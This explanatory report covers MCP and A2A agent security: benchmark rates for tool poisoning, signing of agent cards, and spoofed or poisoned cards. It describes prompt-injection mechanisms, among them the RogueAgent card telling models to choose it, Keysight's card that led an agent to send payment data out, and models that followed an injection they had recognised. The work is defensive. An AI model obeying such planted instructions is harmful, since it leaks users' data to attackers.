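| Cursor | several, by default setting | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe |

The journal version, *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analysis of Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (2026), also tested the seven applications for static validation, which means checking a tool's description before the model reads it. The researchers registered obviously malicious tools and watched for a warning or a rejection. Five applications did no static validation, and the other two did some.

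Yet 16 of the 28 attacks failed completely. Huang and colleagues attribute the blocked file theft in Claude Desktop, Cline and Continue to refusals by Claude Sonnet 4.5, and four of the blocked scripts to refusals by the model.

They nevertheless argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, since the same model gave different results in different clients. Their results don't support this well. The only clean comparison is between the three clients that ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 and no other model, and each stopped three attacks and partly stopped the fourth. Cursor did far worse, but it also ran different models, so we can't tell whether the client or the models were at fault.

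The application's own effect is easier to see after the model has been misled. Continue showed the real address when the user pointed at the disguised link. Cursor gave its agent access to the whole file system by default, so an attacker could steal more through a misled model. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed every argument before a call, but the user had to scroll sideways to read long ones. The journal version of the paper acknowledges that a "safe" rating covers only these four attacks on the application versions tested.

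### Models released in 2026

Some recent papers tested older models. *MCP Pitfall Lab* (2026) found that tool poisoning succeeded in 22.6% of 860 runs, but all four of its models came from OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families. *When the Manual Lies* (2026) tested eight models from 2025 or earlier.

*MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks*, a paper for a workshop in November, describes the largest test that includes newer models. Shaikh and Montaruli, who work at Dynatrace, a company that sells software for monitoring computer systems, ran the test in July 2026. They connected each of 18 models to tools in 12 ways, 11 of which used frameworks (libraries for building agents), and ran 45 attack scenarios on each combination.

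In every run, the agent could use a genuine server with tools for handling files and sending web requests, and a malicious server with poisoned tool definitions. The researchers planted a secret in a file, set up a web server to act as the attacker's server, and gave the agent a harmless task. An attack succeeded if the agent made a call targeting the attacker's address or the planted secret, or if the attacker's server received a request.

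Overall, 22.9% of the attacks succeeded, but the models differed enormously:

| Model | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 12.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 14.5% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 43.7% |
| Amazon Nova Pro | 49.7% |

Anthropic's newest models acted on poisoned descriptions much less often than Claude Sonnet 4.5, the opposite of the pattern that Wang and colleagues saw in 2025. Mistral Large 3, however, did so at twice the rate of its predecessor. Refusals had become common for at least one model, Claude Opus 4.8, which explicitly refused in 223 of 530 runs and cited the poisoned description. In four of the ten successful attacks on Claude Sonnet 5, the model identified the prompt injection but still made the harmful call.

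None of the frameworks deliberately checked descriptions for hostile text. Nine of the twelve set-ups had overall attack success rates between 23.4% and 26.1%, so most of the resistance came from the models. The other three differed for mechanical reasons. Pydantic AI, for example, had a lower rate (16.6%) because it rejects two tools with the same name, which stopped 14 of the scenarios before the model saw them. The framework could still affect individual models, and the rate for Llama 4 Maverick varied by 36.5 percentage points across the nine similar set-ups.

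Birhan, Rostamzadeh and colleagues give a less reassuring picture in *COPEX*, a benchmark from October 2026. Their headline average of 64.4% covers 25 kinds of attack, some of which no model could prevent. Two of the 25 use poisoned tool descriptions in the sense used here. One induces the model to make an unnecessary call before the real one, and the other changes the user's parameters. (The row that the paper labels "tool poisoning" measures something else, the use of fabricated validation results.) Each percentage below comes from 15 trials:

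| Model | Unnecessary call | Changed parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 40% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60% | 20% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 67% |
| Gemini 3.1 | 80% | 100% |
| Grok 4.3 | 80% | 93% |

GPT-5.5's rate is 12.4% in one study and 67% or 80% in the other. Part of the gap probably comes from the tasks. A model may be more likely to make one extra call to a genuine tool than to send a secret file to an unknown address, because the extra call looks less suspicious. DeepSeek-R1 shows a proportionally larger gap, with 70.9% in MCPTox and 3.6% in the July test. Because the rate depends on the attacks and the scoring rule as well as the model, comparisons are safest within a single study.

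Studies that test both older and newer models suggest some improvement. *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) covers a related system in which web pages offer tools to agents. It compares two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with three newer ones, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of the five attacks that relied on how a tool was described, three had a lower average success rate against the newer models and two had the same rate. But one of the five worked on Claude Opus 4.6 50% of the time, compared with 30% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

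### Why a benchmark rate is not a rate of harm

Suppose Ana's assistant runs on a model with a 12% success rate in one of these tests. This doesn't mean that she has a 12% chance of losing money or data. The benchmarks begin after the attack has reached the model, as Birhan and colleagues point out about their own figures. For Ana to suffer harm, all of the following must happen:

- She connects a server with a poisoned description.
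- She makes a request that triggers the hostile instruction.
- The model follows it.
- The assistant has a tool that can do what the attacker wants.
- Neither Ana nor any other safeguard stops the call.

A benchmark measures the third step and is set up so that most of the others favour the attacker. Wang and colleagues wrote requests to suit each attack, and Shaikh and Montaruli gave every agent a secret and the tools to send it away. Even so, only 255 of the 2,113 successful attacks in the July test delivered the secret to the attacker's web server. That number somewhat understates the danger, because about half of the successes were calls to the malicious server's own tools. The researchers had built those tools to record calls without sending anything on, but a real attacker would have received whatever the calls contained.

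The average success rate can also understate the risk from a determined attacker, who can choose the method that works best. In the July test, descriptions that combined Chinese or German text with a claim of official authority succeeded 66.0% of the time. A poisoned description also stays in place as long as the server is connected, so it may have many chances to work, but these chances are far from independent. When Shaikh and Montaruli repeated their whole test, 93.5% of the individual combinations gave the same result. A model that resists or follows a particular description once will probably do the same again in the same situation.

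### Poisoned descriptions on public servers

Ana's chance of connecting a poisoned server depends on how common they are. Huang and colleagues cite a study by Hasan and colleagues that analysed the code of 1,899 open-source MCP servers and found tool poisoning in 5.5% of them. This figure doesn't measure the share of servers run by attackers, because software that searches for suspicious descriptions has to go by their wording, and honest developers use much of the same wording. For example, "Always call `list_calendars` before this tool" is an instruction to the model about another tool, but it may be good advice.

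Shaikh and Montaruli tested a scanner that looks for suspicious patterns of text. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios, but also 7.2% of 125 harmless descriptions. At those rates, if 10 of 1,000 public descriptions were poisoned, the scanner would flag about 4 of them and about 71 of the 990 harmless ones, so only about one warning in 17 would be correct.

Hasan and colleagues used a different method, which may have a lower error rate. But the reported share is only 5.5%, so false alarms could account for a good part of it unless someone has checked the matches by hand. A survey can also miss attacks, because a server may show different descriptions to different callers or change them later.

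### A host with twenty servers

Even a small share of poisoned servers matters to someone who connects many of them. Suppose each server has a 1% chance of being poisoned, a figure chosen only for illustration, and that the chances are independent. The probability that a given server is clean is 0.99, so for a host with 20 servers:

P(at least one poisoned) = 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

Ana would have about an 18% chance of loading at least one poisoned description. Through shadowing, a single server with a poisoned description could misdirect how the model uses the other 19.

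The chances may well not be independent. Several of Ana's servers could come from the same publisher or include the same software library, so one break-in could poison them all. If all 20 shared a single point of failure, the chance of loading at least one poisoned description would be only 1%, but if that happened, she would load 20 of them. However the servers are connected, the chance of loading at least one can't exceed 20%, the sum of the individual chances.

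The result therefore depends more on the assumed 1% than on the assumption of independence. If Ana picks obscure servers from unvetted lists and each has a 5% chance of being poisoned, the same formula gives about 64%. The figure might be much lower for a company that admits only servers it has reviewed, at least until one of those servers changes its descriptions.

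## How agent cards declare identity and skills, and what a signature proves

Ana's assistant learns where to send the booking and how to log in from the agent card, which the travel company writes about its own agent. Much like an MCP host reading tool descriptions, the assistant gets most of its information about the other party from that party. A2A 1.0 adds a safeguard that MCP lacks for tool descriptions by letting publishers sign their cards.

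### What a card contains

The travel company's card might look like this, with the signature shortened:

```
{"name": "Flight Booking Agent",
 "description": "Finds and books flights in Europe.",
 "provider": {"organization": "Example Travel Ltd",
              "url": "https://travel.example"},
 "version": "2.1.0",
 "supportedInterfaces": [
   {"url": "https://agent.travel.example/a2a",
    "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC", "protocolVersion": "1.0"}],
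 "capabilities": {"streaming": true, "extendedAgentCard": true},
 "defaultInputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "defaultOutputModes": ["text/plain"],
 "skills": [
   {"id": "book-flights", "name": "Book flights",
    "description": "Books the cheapest available fare.",
    "tags": ["travel", "flights"]}],
 "securitySchemes": {
   "login": {"oauth2SecurityScheme": {"flows": {"authorizationCode": {
     "authorizationUrl": "https://login.travel.example/authorize",
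     "tokenUrl": "https://login.travel.example/token",
     "scopes": {"bookings:write": "Book and change trips"},
     "pkceRequired": true}}}}},
 "signatures": [{"protected": "eyJhbGci...", "signature": "QFdkNLNs..."}]}
```

The A2A specification advises programs to reject a card that lacks a required field. That only establishes that the field is there. Very little in the protocol establishes that its contents are true:

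| Field | Required | What A2A offers to verify it |
|---|---|---|
| `name`, `description`, `version` | Yes | Nothing |
| `provider` | No | Nothing |
| `supportedInterfaces` | Yes | TLS shows who controls the domain in each address |
| `capabilities` | Yes | The client finds out by using them |
| `skills` | Yes | Nothing |
| `securitySchemes` | No | The client finds out whether the login works |
| `signatures` | No | The client can check them with a public key |

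Anyone can put "Example Travel Ltd" in the `provider` field. The specification does not require the provider's website, the agent's address and the place where the client found the card to share a domain. Such a rule would cause trouble for honest companies, many of which run their software on another company's servers.

The interfaces are the addresses where the agent accepts messages, in order of preference, and the client uses the first one it supports. In production, each must be an HTTPS address, and the client should check its certificate. But the client got the address from the card, so if the card is false, TLS secures a connection to the wrong party.

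False claims about capabilities are mostly a nuisance. If the company's agent claims to support streaming (sending updates while it works) but doesn't, the problem shows up the first time the assistant tries to use streaming.

A false skill description is harder to detect. The specification calls skills "largely a descriptive concept", and each has an identifier, a name, a description and some tags, with optional examples. Ghumare points out that A2A gives these entries no defined meaning, so the client's language model, or a routing table written by the client's developer, has to match a task to a skill. Ana's assistant may choose this agent because its card advertises the cheapest available fare, and the booking can succeed even if a cheaper fare exists. Because a model often reads the description, an attacker can also put hostile instructions in it.

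### Three ways to find a card

If the assistant already knows the company's domain, it can fetch the card from a fixed location, `https://travel.example/.well-known/agent-card.json`. TLS shows that the card came from whoever controls `travel.example`, which is useful evidence if Ana has dealt with the company at that address before. The assistant can't use this method to find a company it has never heard of. Many guides from 2025 give the file name as `agent.json`, which version 0.3 replaced on 30 July 2025, according to the Agentic AI Foundation.

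A client can find agents by searching a registry, a service that collects cards from many agents. The guide *Agent Discovery in A2A* describes searches by skill, tag or provider name. A2A doesn't define a standard interface for registries, and Ghumare expects companies with many agents to build or buy their own. When a card comes from a registry, TLS identifies the registry, not the company offering the agent. How far the client can trust the listing depends on what the registry's operator checked before accepting the card.

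A developer or administrator can also put the card, or its address, directly into the client's settings. The strength of the evidence for the card then depends on that person's reasons for choosing it. The A2A Project considers this suitable for fixed relationships between known agents, but notes that someone may have to update the client when the remote agent's card changes.

Clients may keep a copy of a card instead of fetching it for every task. A2A recommends following standard web caching rules: the server sets how long a copy stays fresh, and the client checks whether the card has changed once that time is up.

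### The fuller card for authenticated callers

An agent can keep a more detailed card for callers who have logged in. The travel company might use one to show business customers a skill for booking negotiated fares. The agent announces this card with `extendedAgentCard` in its public card, as in the example above. To fetch it, a client must authenticate with one of the methods listed in the public card. The agent may return different contents to different callers. The client should use the extended card in place of the public one for the rest of its session, or until the card's version changes.

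*Agent-SD-JWT* (2026), an Internet-Draft that proposes a new card format, objects that existing cards reveal all of an agent's capabilities during discovery. The extended card already partly addresses this objection, since a company can leave sensitive skills out of the public version. The draft's format would build on a standard for selective disclosure, which lets the holder of a signed document reveal only some parts of it.

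The login that protects the extended card gives the agent evidence about the client, but it doesn't verify the extra skills listed in the card, which are still the agent's own claims. The extended card is also not a safe place for secrets, and the specification advises against putting internal addresses or credentials in it.

### How the client agent logs in

A2A has no login method of its own. Red Hat (2025) describes its approach as treating agents like standard enterprise applications, so a company can reuse the login systems it already has. The guide *Enterprise Implementation of A2A* explains that the messages themselves don't carry the user's or client's identity, which the two sides establish at the HTTP level instead:

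1. The client reads the accepted methods in the card's `securitySchemes` field.
2. It obtains a credential by some process outside A2A. Ana might log in on the travel company's website, or the company might issue an API key to the assistant's developer.
3. It attaches the credential to every request, usually in an HTTP header.
4. The remote agent must check every request against the requirements it declared.

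A card can list five kinds of method:

| Method | What the client presents |
|---|---|
| API key | A fixed secret in a header, a cookie or the web address |
| HTTP authentication | A password or token in the `Authorization` header |
| OAuth 2.0 | An access token from an authorization server |
| OpenID Connect | A token from a login service that also confirms who the user is |
| Mutual TLS | The client's own certificate, when the connection opens |

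The authentication methods an agent card can list vary widely in how well they prove the client's identity to the remote agent. With mutual TLS, the client proves that it holds a private key without sending the key. Anyone who copies an API key can use it, and a key in a web address can easily end up in a server's logs. A card may also list no method, since the field is optional.

A2A's authentication rules are much shorter than MCP's. They don't tell the client to check an authorization server's issuer or to name the audience of the token it requests. A dishonest agent could list the calendar provider's login service in its card, much as the dishonest restaurant server did under MCP, and the client's developer would have to provide the defence.

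Version 1.0 did modernise the OAuth flows, the procedures by which a client can get a token:

| Flow | How the client gets a token | Change in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization code | The user approves in a browser, and the client exchanges a code | New field to declare that PKCE is required |
| Client credentials | The client logs in as itself, with no user | None |
| Device code | The user enters a short code on another device | Added |
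| Implicit | The authorization server returns the token through the browser's address bar | Removed or deprecated |
| Password | The user gives her password to the client | Removed or deprecated |

The documents differ on the last two entries. A2A Protocol lists the implicit and password flows as removed, because the implicit flow can leak tokens through browser history and the password flow exposes passwords to clients. The specification still defines both flows but marks them as deprecated. New cards shouldn't use either, but a client may encounter a card that does.

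The new PKCE field is weaker than MCP's rule that clients must require PKCE. The field is optional, and its description only recommends PKCE for clients in general, though it says clients that can't keep a secret should always use it.

### How a provider signs a card

The signer and the verifier have to start from exactly the same bytes, and JSON makes this awkward because two programs can write the same card differently. The documentation for Common Agent Runtime's *car-a2a 0.6.0*, a bridge between another agent system and A2A, gives the example of common Rust and Python libraries that put fields in different orders. A2A therefore uses the JSON Canonicalization Scheme (RFC 8785), which defines a single way to write any JSON document. The travel company signs its card as follows:

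1. It removes the `signatures` field, because a signature can't cover itself. It also removes certain fields that hold only default values, such as an empty list of extensions.
2. It writes the rest in canonical form, with the fields sorted by name, no unnecessary spaces, and numbers and text in a standard notation.
3. It writes a short header that gives the signature algorithm (`alg`), a label for the key (`kid`) and the type (`typ`). The header may also give a web address for the public key (`jku`).
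4. It encodes the header and the canonical card in base64url, an alphabet that is safe in web addresses, and joins them with a full stop.
5. It signs the result with its private key, and puts the encoded header and the signature into the card's `signatures` field.

This is the JSON Web Signature format, except that the signature entry omits the signed text. The verifier rebuilds that text by repeating steps 1 and 2 on the card it received. It then finds the public key, through the header or in its own store of trusted keys, and checks the signature.

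Removing default values is easy to get wrong. Required fields stay even if they are empty, and so does an optional setting such as `"streaming": false` if the company set it explicitly. An empty list is removed unless the field is required. But the specification's shorter instructions for signers and verifiers say only to remove properties with default values. A developer who followed them literally would drop an empty required `description`, produce different bytes, and reject a correctly signed card. That failure is safe in itself, but a developer who sees it often may be tempted to turn the check off.

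### A three-field example

Take a card with only three fields that hold anything (a real one needs more), plus an empty list:

```
{"version": "1.0.0",
 "name": "Booking Agent",
 "skills": [{"id": "book-flights"}],
 "securityRequirements": []}
```

The signer drops the empty list and writes the rest in canonical form:

```
{"name":"Booking Agent","skills":[{"id":"book-flights"}],"version":"1.0.0"}
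```

Real signatures use a fingerprint called a SHA-256 hash and very large numbers, but small numbers show how the check works. Suppose the fingerprint is the number of characters in the canonical text, divided by 33, keeping only the remainder. The text has 75 characters, so the fingerprint is 9. The company's private key is 7, and its public key is the pair 3 and 33. In a miniature version of RSA, one of the algorithms that A2A allows, the company signs by raising the fingerprint to the power of 7, and the assistant checks by raising the signature to the power of 3:

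signature = 9⁷ mod 33 = 15

check: 15³ mod 33 = 9

The result matches the fingerprint of the card, so the signature is valid. Now someone changes the skill to `book-hotels` on the way:

```
{"name":"Booking Agent","skills":[{"id":"book-hotels"}],"version":"1.0.0"}
```

This text has 74 characters, so its fingerprint is 8. The old signature still gives 9, so the assistant rejects the card. The attacker needs a signature that gives 8 but doesn't have the private key to make one.

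With numbers this small, the attacker could find one by trial and error (it is 2, because 2³ = 8). A change that kept the length the same would also go unnoticed. SHA-256 and full-sized keys make both attacks impractical. The real signature also covers the header, which this small example leaves out, so an attacker can't change the key's address in a signed card without making the signature invalid.

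### What signers and verifiers must do

A2A has strict rules about how to sign and verify, but neither side has to do it:

| Action | Status in A2A 1.0 |
|---|---|
| Sign the card | Optional |
| Put the card in canonical form before signing | Required |
| Give the algorithm and key label in the header | Required |
| Give the key's web address in the header | Optional |
| Verify at least one signature before trusting a card | Recommended |
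| Fetch public keys over HTTPS | Recommended |
| Refuse expired or revoked keys | Required |

Another passage in the specification makes a weaker recommendation, to verify signatures "when present". A client that follows only this recommendation accepts unsigned cards, so an attacker who can alter the card can also delete its signature to avoid the check. The client can prevent this only if it requires every card to be signed, or knows from another source that the travel company always signs its cards.

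Software libraries also leave verification to the developer. *Card Signing*, from the documentation for the agent framework AG2, describes signing and verification as separate options that a developer has to switch on. Both use functions from an optional add-on to the official Python library for A2A, and installing AG2 with ordinary A2A support doesn't install that add-on. Ghumare describes similar functions in the official JavaScript library, which developers don't have to write but do have to connect to their own code. If they don't, the client accepts unsigned and altered cards. The A2A project also maintains libraries for Java, Go, C# and Rust, where the defaults may differ.

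Once a developer supplies a verifier, AG2 rejects unsigned cards. It checks the cards it fetches itself, extended cards, and cards loaded from a registry or disk. The developer must also list the acceptable algorithms, because if the client used whatever algorithm was specified in the header, an attacker might choose one that made the check meaningless.

A signature can also get lost between the provider and the client. Google Cloud's *AgentCard* documents a trimmed version of the card with only five fields: name, description, interfaces, version and skills. It has no field for signatures, and even if the original signature were sent with the trimmed card, verification would fail if the trimming had removed fields that the signature covered.

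### What a valid signature proves

A successful signature check shows that the holder of the private key signed exactly this card, wherever the assistant got its copy. A company can therefore let a registry distribute its card without trusting the registry not to edit it.

The specification makes the stronger claim that signatures let clients verify that a card "originates from the claimed provider". This is true only if the client already knows which key belongs to that provider. Ghumare correctly advises developers to verify the signature and then decide separately whether they would delegate work to the organisation behind the key.

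A signature doesn't narrow down who made it if the private key is public. Lumar's *A2A agent card*, the documentation for a tool that audits cards, describes a check for signing keys copied from the examples in published internet standards. The private keys in those examples are public, so anyone can use them to produce a valid signature.

The signature doesn't show whether the agent has the skills listed on the card. If the travel company promises the cheapest fare on a signed card, the signature makes the promise harder to deny but doesn't make the company more likely to keep it. The signature also doesn't establish that the software answering at the address is the software described on the card, since the company could replace its agent and leave the card unchanged.

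A signature also does not show that a card is current. Neither the card nor the signature header has a standard field for an expiry date. If the travel company moves its agent and lets the old domain lapse, someone else could register that domain and circulate the old card. The card's signature would remain valid for as long as clients accepted the key.

A signature does not show how much care went into signing the card. Some servers adjust their card for each request, and AG2 signs the adjusted version automatically, so an intruder who gains control of the server may be able to publish a false card with a genuine signature. AG2 recommends keeping the private key outside the server process where possible, for example in a key management service. That stops the intruder from copying the key, but the service might still sign whatever the compromised server sends it.

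### When the card points to its own key

To check a signature, the assistant needs the travel company's public key, and the easiest place to look is the `jku` address in the signature's header. But whoever signed the card chose that address. Suppose a criminal wants to pass off an agent as the travel company's:

1. The criminal writes a card with "Example Travel Ltd" as the provider and their own server as the interface.
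2. They create a new pair of keys and publish the public key at `https://keys.attacker.example/jwks.json`.
3. They sign the card with the private key and put that address in the header.
4. The assistant fetches the key from that address and checks the signature, which is valid.

Every step follows the rules for signing and verifying. HTTPS shows only that the key came from `keys.attacker.example`. The key label doesn't prove who signed the card, because the criminal can use the same label as the travel company. The criminal could also take a genuine card, change the agent's address and add a second signature. The company's signature would fail, but under A2A, clients should verify at least one signature, and the criminal's would pass.

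In the official Python software, as AG2 describes it, the developer supplies a function that receives the key's label and address and returns a key. If the function fetches the key from whatever address it is given, it is open to this attack. AG2's example ignores both values and always returns one key that the client already has, which is safe but works for only one provider. A function that follows addresses from strangers also needs protection against internal addresses, a problem MCP clients also face during discovery.

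A client can avoid this circularity by keeping its own list of trusted keys, which A2A allows. Ana's employer might get the travel company's key while signing a contract and store it under the company's name. This gives the strongest evidence of identity, but someone has to get and store a key for every provider, and it doesn't help with an agent the assistant has just found.

A compromise is for the client to accept a key only from a domain it already associates with the provider. If the assistant knows that the travel company owns `travel.example`, it can require the key's address to be on that domain and reject the criminal's card. The signature then proves roughly what TLS would have proved if the assistant had fetched the card directly from the company. Bernstein, an A2A implementation, publishes its keys under the same web path as its card. If a client fetches both from there, the signature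 adds little, because anyone who took over the web server could replace both. The signature adds more if the client got the card from a registry, because the client can trace the card back to the domain.

The specification doesn't require either arrangement. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, an article from the software vendor API7, argues that the client or gateway needs a trust policy covering which signers to accept, how to obtain their keys, which algorithms to allow, and what to do when a provider revokes a key or card.

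Storing their own copies of keys is the safest option for clients, but it makes revocation harder. A2A forbids clients to use a revoked key but doesn't define how they learn of the revocation. If the travel company's key leaks, the company can delete it from its website, and clients that fetch the key again will stop accepting it. A client with its own stored copy will keep trusting the stolen key until someone tells its administrator. Planned key replacements are easier because a card can carry signatures from both the old and new keys, and clients that trust either key will accept it.

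## Spoofed, exaggerated and poisoned agent cards

An agent card can mislead a client in three ways. A spoofed card uses another party's identity, so Ana's assistant mistakes a criminal's agent for the travel company's and hands over her booking. An exaggerated card correctly identifies whose agent it describes but overstates what that agent can do. A poisoned card contains instructions for the model that reads it, as a poisoned tool description does in MCP, and can do harm even if the assistant never gives the agent a task.

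A single card can be spoofed, exaggerated and poisoned at once, and published accounts often don't distinguish between the three. The distinction is useful because a check that stops one may have no effect on another.

### How a spoofed card reaches the client

A criminal who copies the travel company's card has to change at least one thing, usually the agent's address, because an exact copy would send the assistant to the company itself. Ghumare calls this shadowing, where a card imitates a trusted one and changes only the address. (In MCP, shadowing means using one tool's description to change how the model uses another tool.) The altered card can reach Ana's assistant by several routes.

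*Building A Secure Agentic AI Application Leveraging A2A Protocol* (2025), an early threat analysis, describes spoofing as publishing a forged card at a malicious domain. The criminal might register the look-alike domain `trave1.example`, with the digit 1 in place of the letter l. *Deep Dive MCP and A2A Attack Vectors for AI Agents* also describes replacing a dot with a hyphen, so that `agent-travel.example` passes for `agent.travel.example`. The assistant may reach the wrong domain because Ana mistyped the address or its model took a link from a web page.

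TLS doesn't stop a criminal from publishing a forged agent card on a domain that resembles a company's, because the criminal can get a valid certificate for that domain. It does stop an impostor who intercepts traffic to the company's genuine domain. A signature stops the forgery only if the assistant requires one made with a key it already holds for the company.

The criminal can instead submit the card to a registry under the company's name. *From Prompt Injections to Protocol Exploits* (2025) lists rogue agent registration as a separate threat and recommends strict admission rules.

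Models are poor at picking the genuine agent card out of a list of imitations. *A2ASECBENCH* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with sets of eleven cards, one genuine and ten subtly altered, all written by a language model. On average, the five models tested, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, failed to identify the genuine card about 82% of the time in each of three settings: travel, healthcare and finance.

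The 82% failure rate is high in large part because there were ten imitations for each genuine card. A program that picked a card at random would fail 10 times in 11, or 91% of the time, and with only one imitation it would fail half the time. The models did only slightly better than chance, which is more informative than the 82% itself. A more capable model might not do much better, because a careful forger can copy everything in the text that makes a card look genuine.

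TLS is little help with a registry entry because it identifies the registry, not the company named in the entry. The signature check that exposes a look-alike domain also works for registry entries.

An intruder who takes over the travel company's web server can replace the card at its genuine address. *A survey of agent interoperability protocols* (2025) calls this kind of tampering "spoofing". TLS doesn't detect the change, because the server still presents the company's own certificate. Checking the card's signature reveals the change only if the intruder can't use the signing key and the client got the public key from somewhere other than that server.

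In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) consider this worse than a newly registered malicious domain. The intruder now benefits from any trust the company has earned, including a place on a client's list of approved agents.

A company that runs its own agents can add a check to the platform they run on. Red Hat's *Who’s really calling?* (2026) describes how Kagenti, a platform for running agents, ties each card to the service account of one program. A look-alike that runs under another account can't serve the card. This doesn't help against an intruder inside the genuine program, and Ana's assistant can't apply it to a travel company whose platform it doesn't control.

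### The agent that claimed to do everything

An agent can attract work without impersonating another agent. Trustwave SpiderLabs, a security research team now part of LevelBlue, demonstrated this in 2025. LevelBlue's *Agent In the Middle* describes the test. A consultant set up a client agent and instructed its language model to choose the most suitable remote agent for each request based on the agents' cards.

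The four remote agents were dummies with fixed replies, all running on one computer. One repeated the user's words, one reported the weather and one converted currencies. The fourth, RogueAgent, was described on its card as doing everything very well, with an instruction always to choose it. None of the cards listed any skills, so the model could base its choice on little besides names and one-line descriptions.

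The user asked what one pound was worth in US dollars. The client agent put the question and the four agents' names and descriptions into the model's prompt. The model's printed reasoning identified the currency converter as designed for this purpose and at one point called it the most appropriate choice. The model then picked RogueAgent because of its claimed versatility and its promise to prioritise tasks.

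According to the article, such a card can win every task. This is plausible because the same rogue description goes into the prompt for every request, and neither the boast nor the instruction is limited to one subject. But the only example in the article is the currency question. The article doesn't name the model or report how often the consultant ran the test, so it shows that the attack can work but not how often.

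The card also mixed exaggeration with mild poisoning, because it included both a claim that the agent does everything well and an instruction always to choose it. Both appear in the model's reasoning, so the test can't establish whether the exaggerated claim alone would have been enough.

An agent that receives every task also receives the data in those tasks. The consultant had in mind an intruder who has broken into one minor agent that receives few requests. The intruder could rewrite that agent's card to attract the other requests, then read them and return false answers, such as a slightly wrong exchange rate.

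A boast alone could have the same effect if the client relied on it. Suppose Ana's assistant scored each agent by adding two marks out of ten, one for how well the agent's subject fits the task and one for the general quality that its card claims. A general agent fits every task moderately well, with a mark of 6. Its true quality is 3, but its card claims 10:

| Task | Flight agent | Hotel agent | Restaurant agent | General agent, true quality | General agent, claimed quality |
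|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book a flight | 9 + 6 = **15** | 2 + 7 = 9 | 1 + 5 = 6 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 10 = **16** |
| Reserve a hotel | 2 + 6 = 8 | 8 + 7 = **15** | 2 + 5 = 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 10 = **16** |
| Book a restaurant | 1 + 6 = 7 | 3 + 7 = 10 | 9 + 5 = **14** | 6 + 3 = 9 | 6 + 10 = **16** |

If the general agent's card gave its true quality, each task would go to the specialist. With the false quality score, the general agent wins all three tasks, because the score counts towards each of them. If the assistant ignored claimed quality and compared only how well each agent fits the task, the specialists would win again, and the general agent would need separate false claims about flights, hotels and restaurants to win all three.

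Language models don't usually add up marks like this, but a sentence of general praise can affect every comparison in the same way.

### The hotel booking that sent data elsewhere

Keysight, which sells equipment and software for testing networks, published a demonstration of card poisoning in March 2026. Keysight's *Agent Card Poisoning* describes a simulated hotel booking. The client agent could fetch web pages, send data to web addresses, run Python code and delegate tasks to remote agents. The attack went as follows:

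1. The client agent fetched and stored the cards of all its remote agents before any user had made a request. One card had hostile instructions in its description.
2. A user asked for a hotel and supplied a name, a destination, dates and payment-card details.
3. The client agent gave its model the request, the complete text of every stored card and a list of the available tools.
4. The model produced a plan that began by sending the whole booking request to an address chosen by the attacker. Only then did the plan delegate the booking to the hotel agent.
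5. The client agent carried out the plan.

The traveller's name, travel details and payment-card information left the system. Each step used a tool the client agent had permission to use, and because the plan still included the booking, the user might not have noticed anything wrong.

theorydelta's *A2A Agent Card Skill Descriptions Are an Unprotected Injection Surface* (2026) credits Keysight with a success rate of 100%. Keysight's own text gives no success rate, number of runs or model name. It follows a single booking, and a model that obeyed such a card only one time in twenty could still produce one successful example. theorydelta does warn that the figure may not apply to other systems, but the figure itself has no basis in the article that it cites.

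Keysight also had a commercial reason to show the attack working, since the article advertises a version of its CyPerf testing product that can simulate it. The result is still credible, because many independent tests of MCP have confirmed the same mechanism, but Keysight's interest is a reason to examine the test conditions. The client agent could send data to any address and pasted the cards into the prompt word for word, and the article mentions no step at which the user could review the plan. Keysight reports no test of a client without these weaknesses. If the client agent could have contacted only approved addresses, the plan would have failed at its first step, even though the model had followed the instruction.

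The demonstration also leaves out the more worrying case, in which a dishonest agent uses a poisoned card to get data from a job given to another agent. A dishonest hotel agent that wins the booking will receive the traveller's name and dates anyway, so poisoning its card gains it less than the list of stolen data suggests. But in Keysight's set-up the model read every stored card before it chose an agent, so a poisoned card from a restaurant agent could in principle have leaked the details of a hotel booking. The article doesn't report a test of this.

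### Evidence from outside demonstrations

No public report appears to describe a victim of a spoofed, exaggerated or poisoned card outside a test. Palo Alto Networks' *Safeguarding AI Agents* lists shadowing and card poisoning as security considerations, and describes hostile card content as "potentially" compromising other agents. Ghumare, however, refers to the two attacks as "field cases" named by Palo Alto Networks, which could suggest real incidents.

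The closest thing to evidence from real use is a survey of public cards by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues. They probed 36.1 million domains and found 310 valid cards. Two people read each card independently, agreed on 300 and settled the rest by discussion. They labelled 282 cards benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious.

The paper quotes part of a card from emc2ai.io that was written to influence agent selection. The card contains a claim of 94.7% accuracy and a statement that its agent, Einstein, "should be the top recommendation" for certain cryptocurrency tasks. The paper doesn't explicitly identify this as the card labelled malicious. The text resembles advertising written for a model instead of a person, and it combines a boast with an instruction, much like RogueAgent's card. The paper gives no evidence that any client agent followed the instruction.

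These counts don't show how common the attacks are. The readers judged only the text of each card and didn't test whether the agent could do what it claimed. They would also have had trouble recognising a good spoof, because its text can match a genuine card in everything but an address. The survey looked for cards at the standard location on public domains, so it would miss those available only through registries or inside companies.

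Attackers already use the same technique elsewhere. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) reports that Google and the security company Forcepoint both found web pages with hidden instructions for AI agents, including complete instructions for a PayPal payment. Google measured a 32% rise in malicious examples between November 2025 and February 2026, though neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* reports that the security vendor Ox Security found prompt injection or tool poisoning in 22% of the MCP servers it had already flagged as suspicious.

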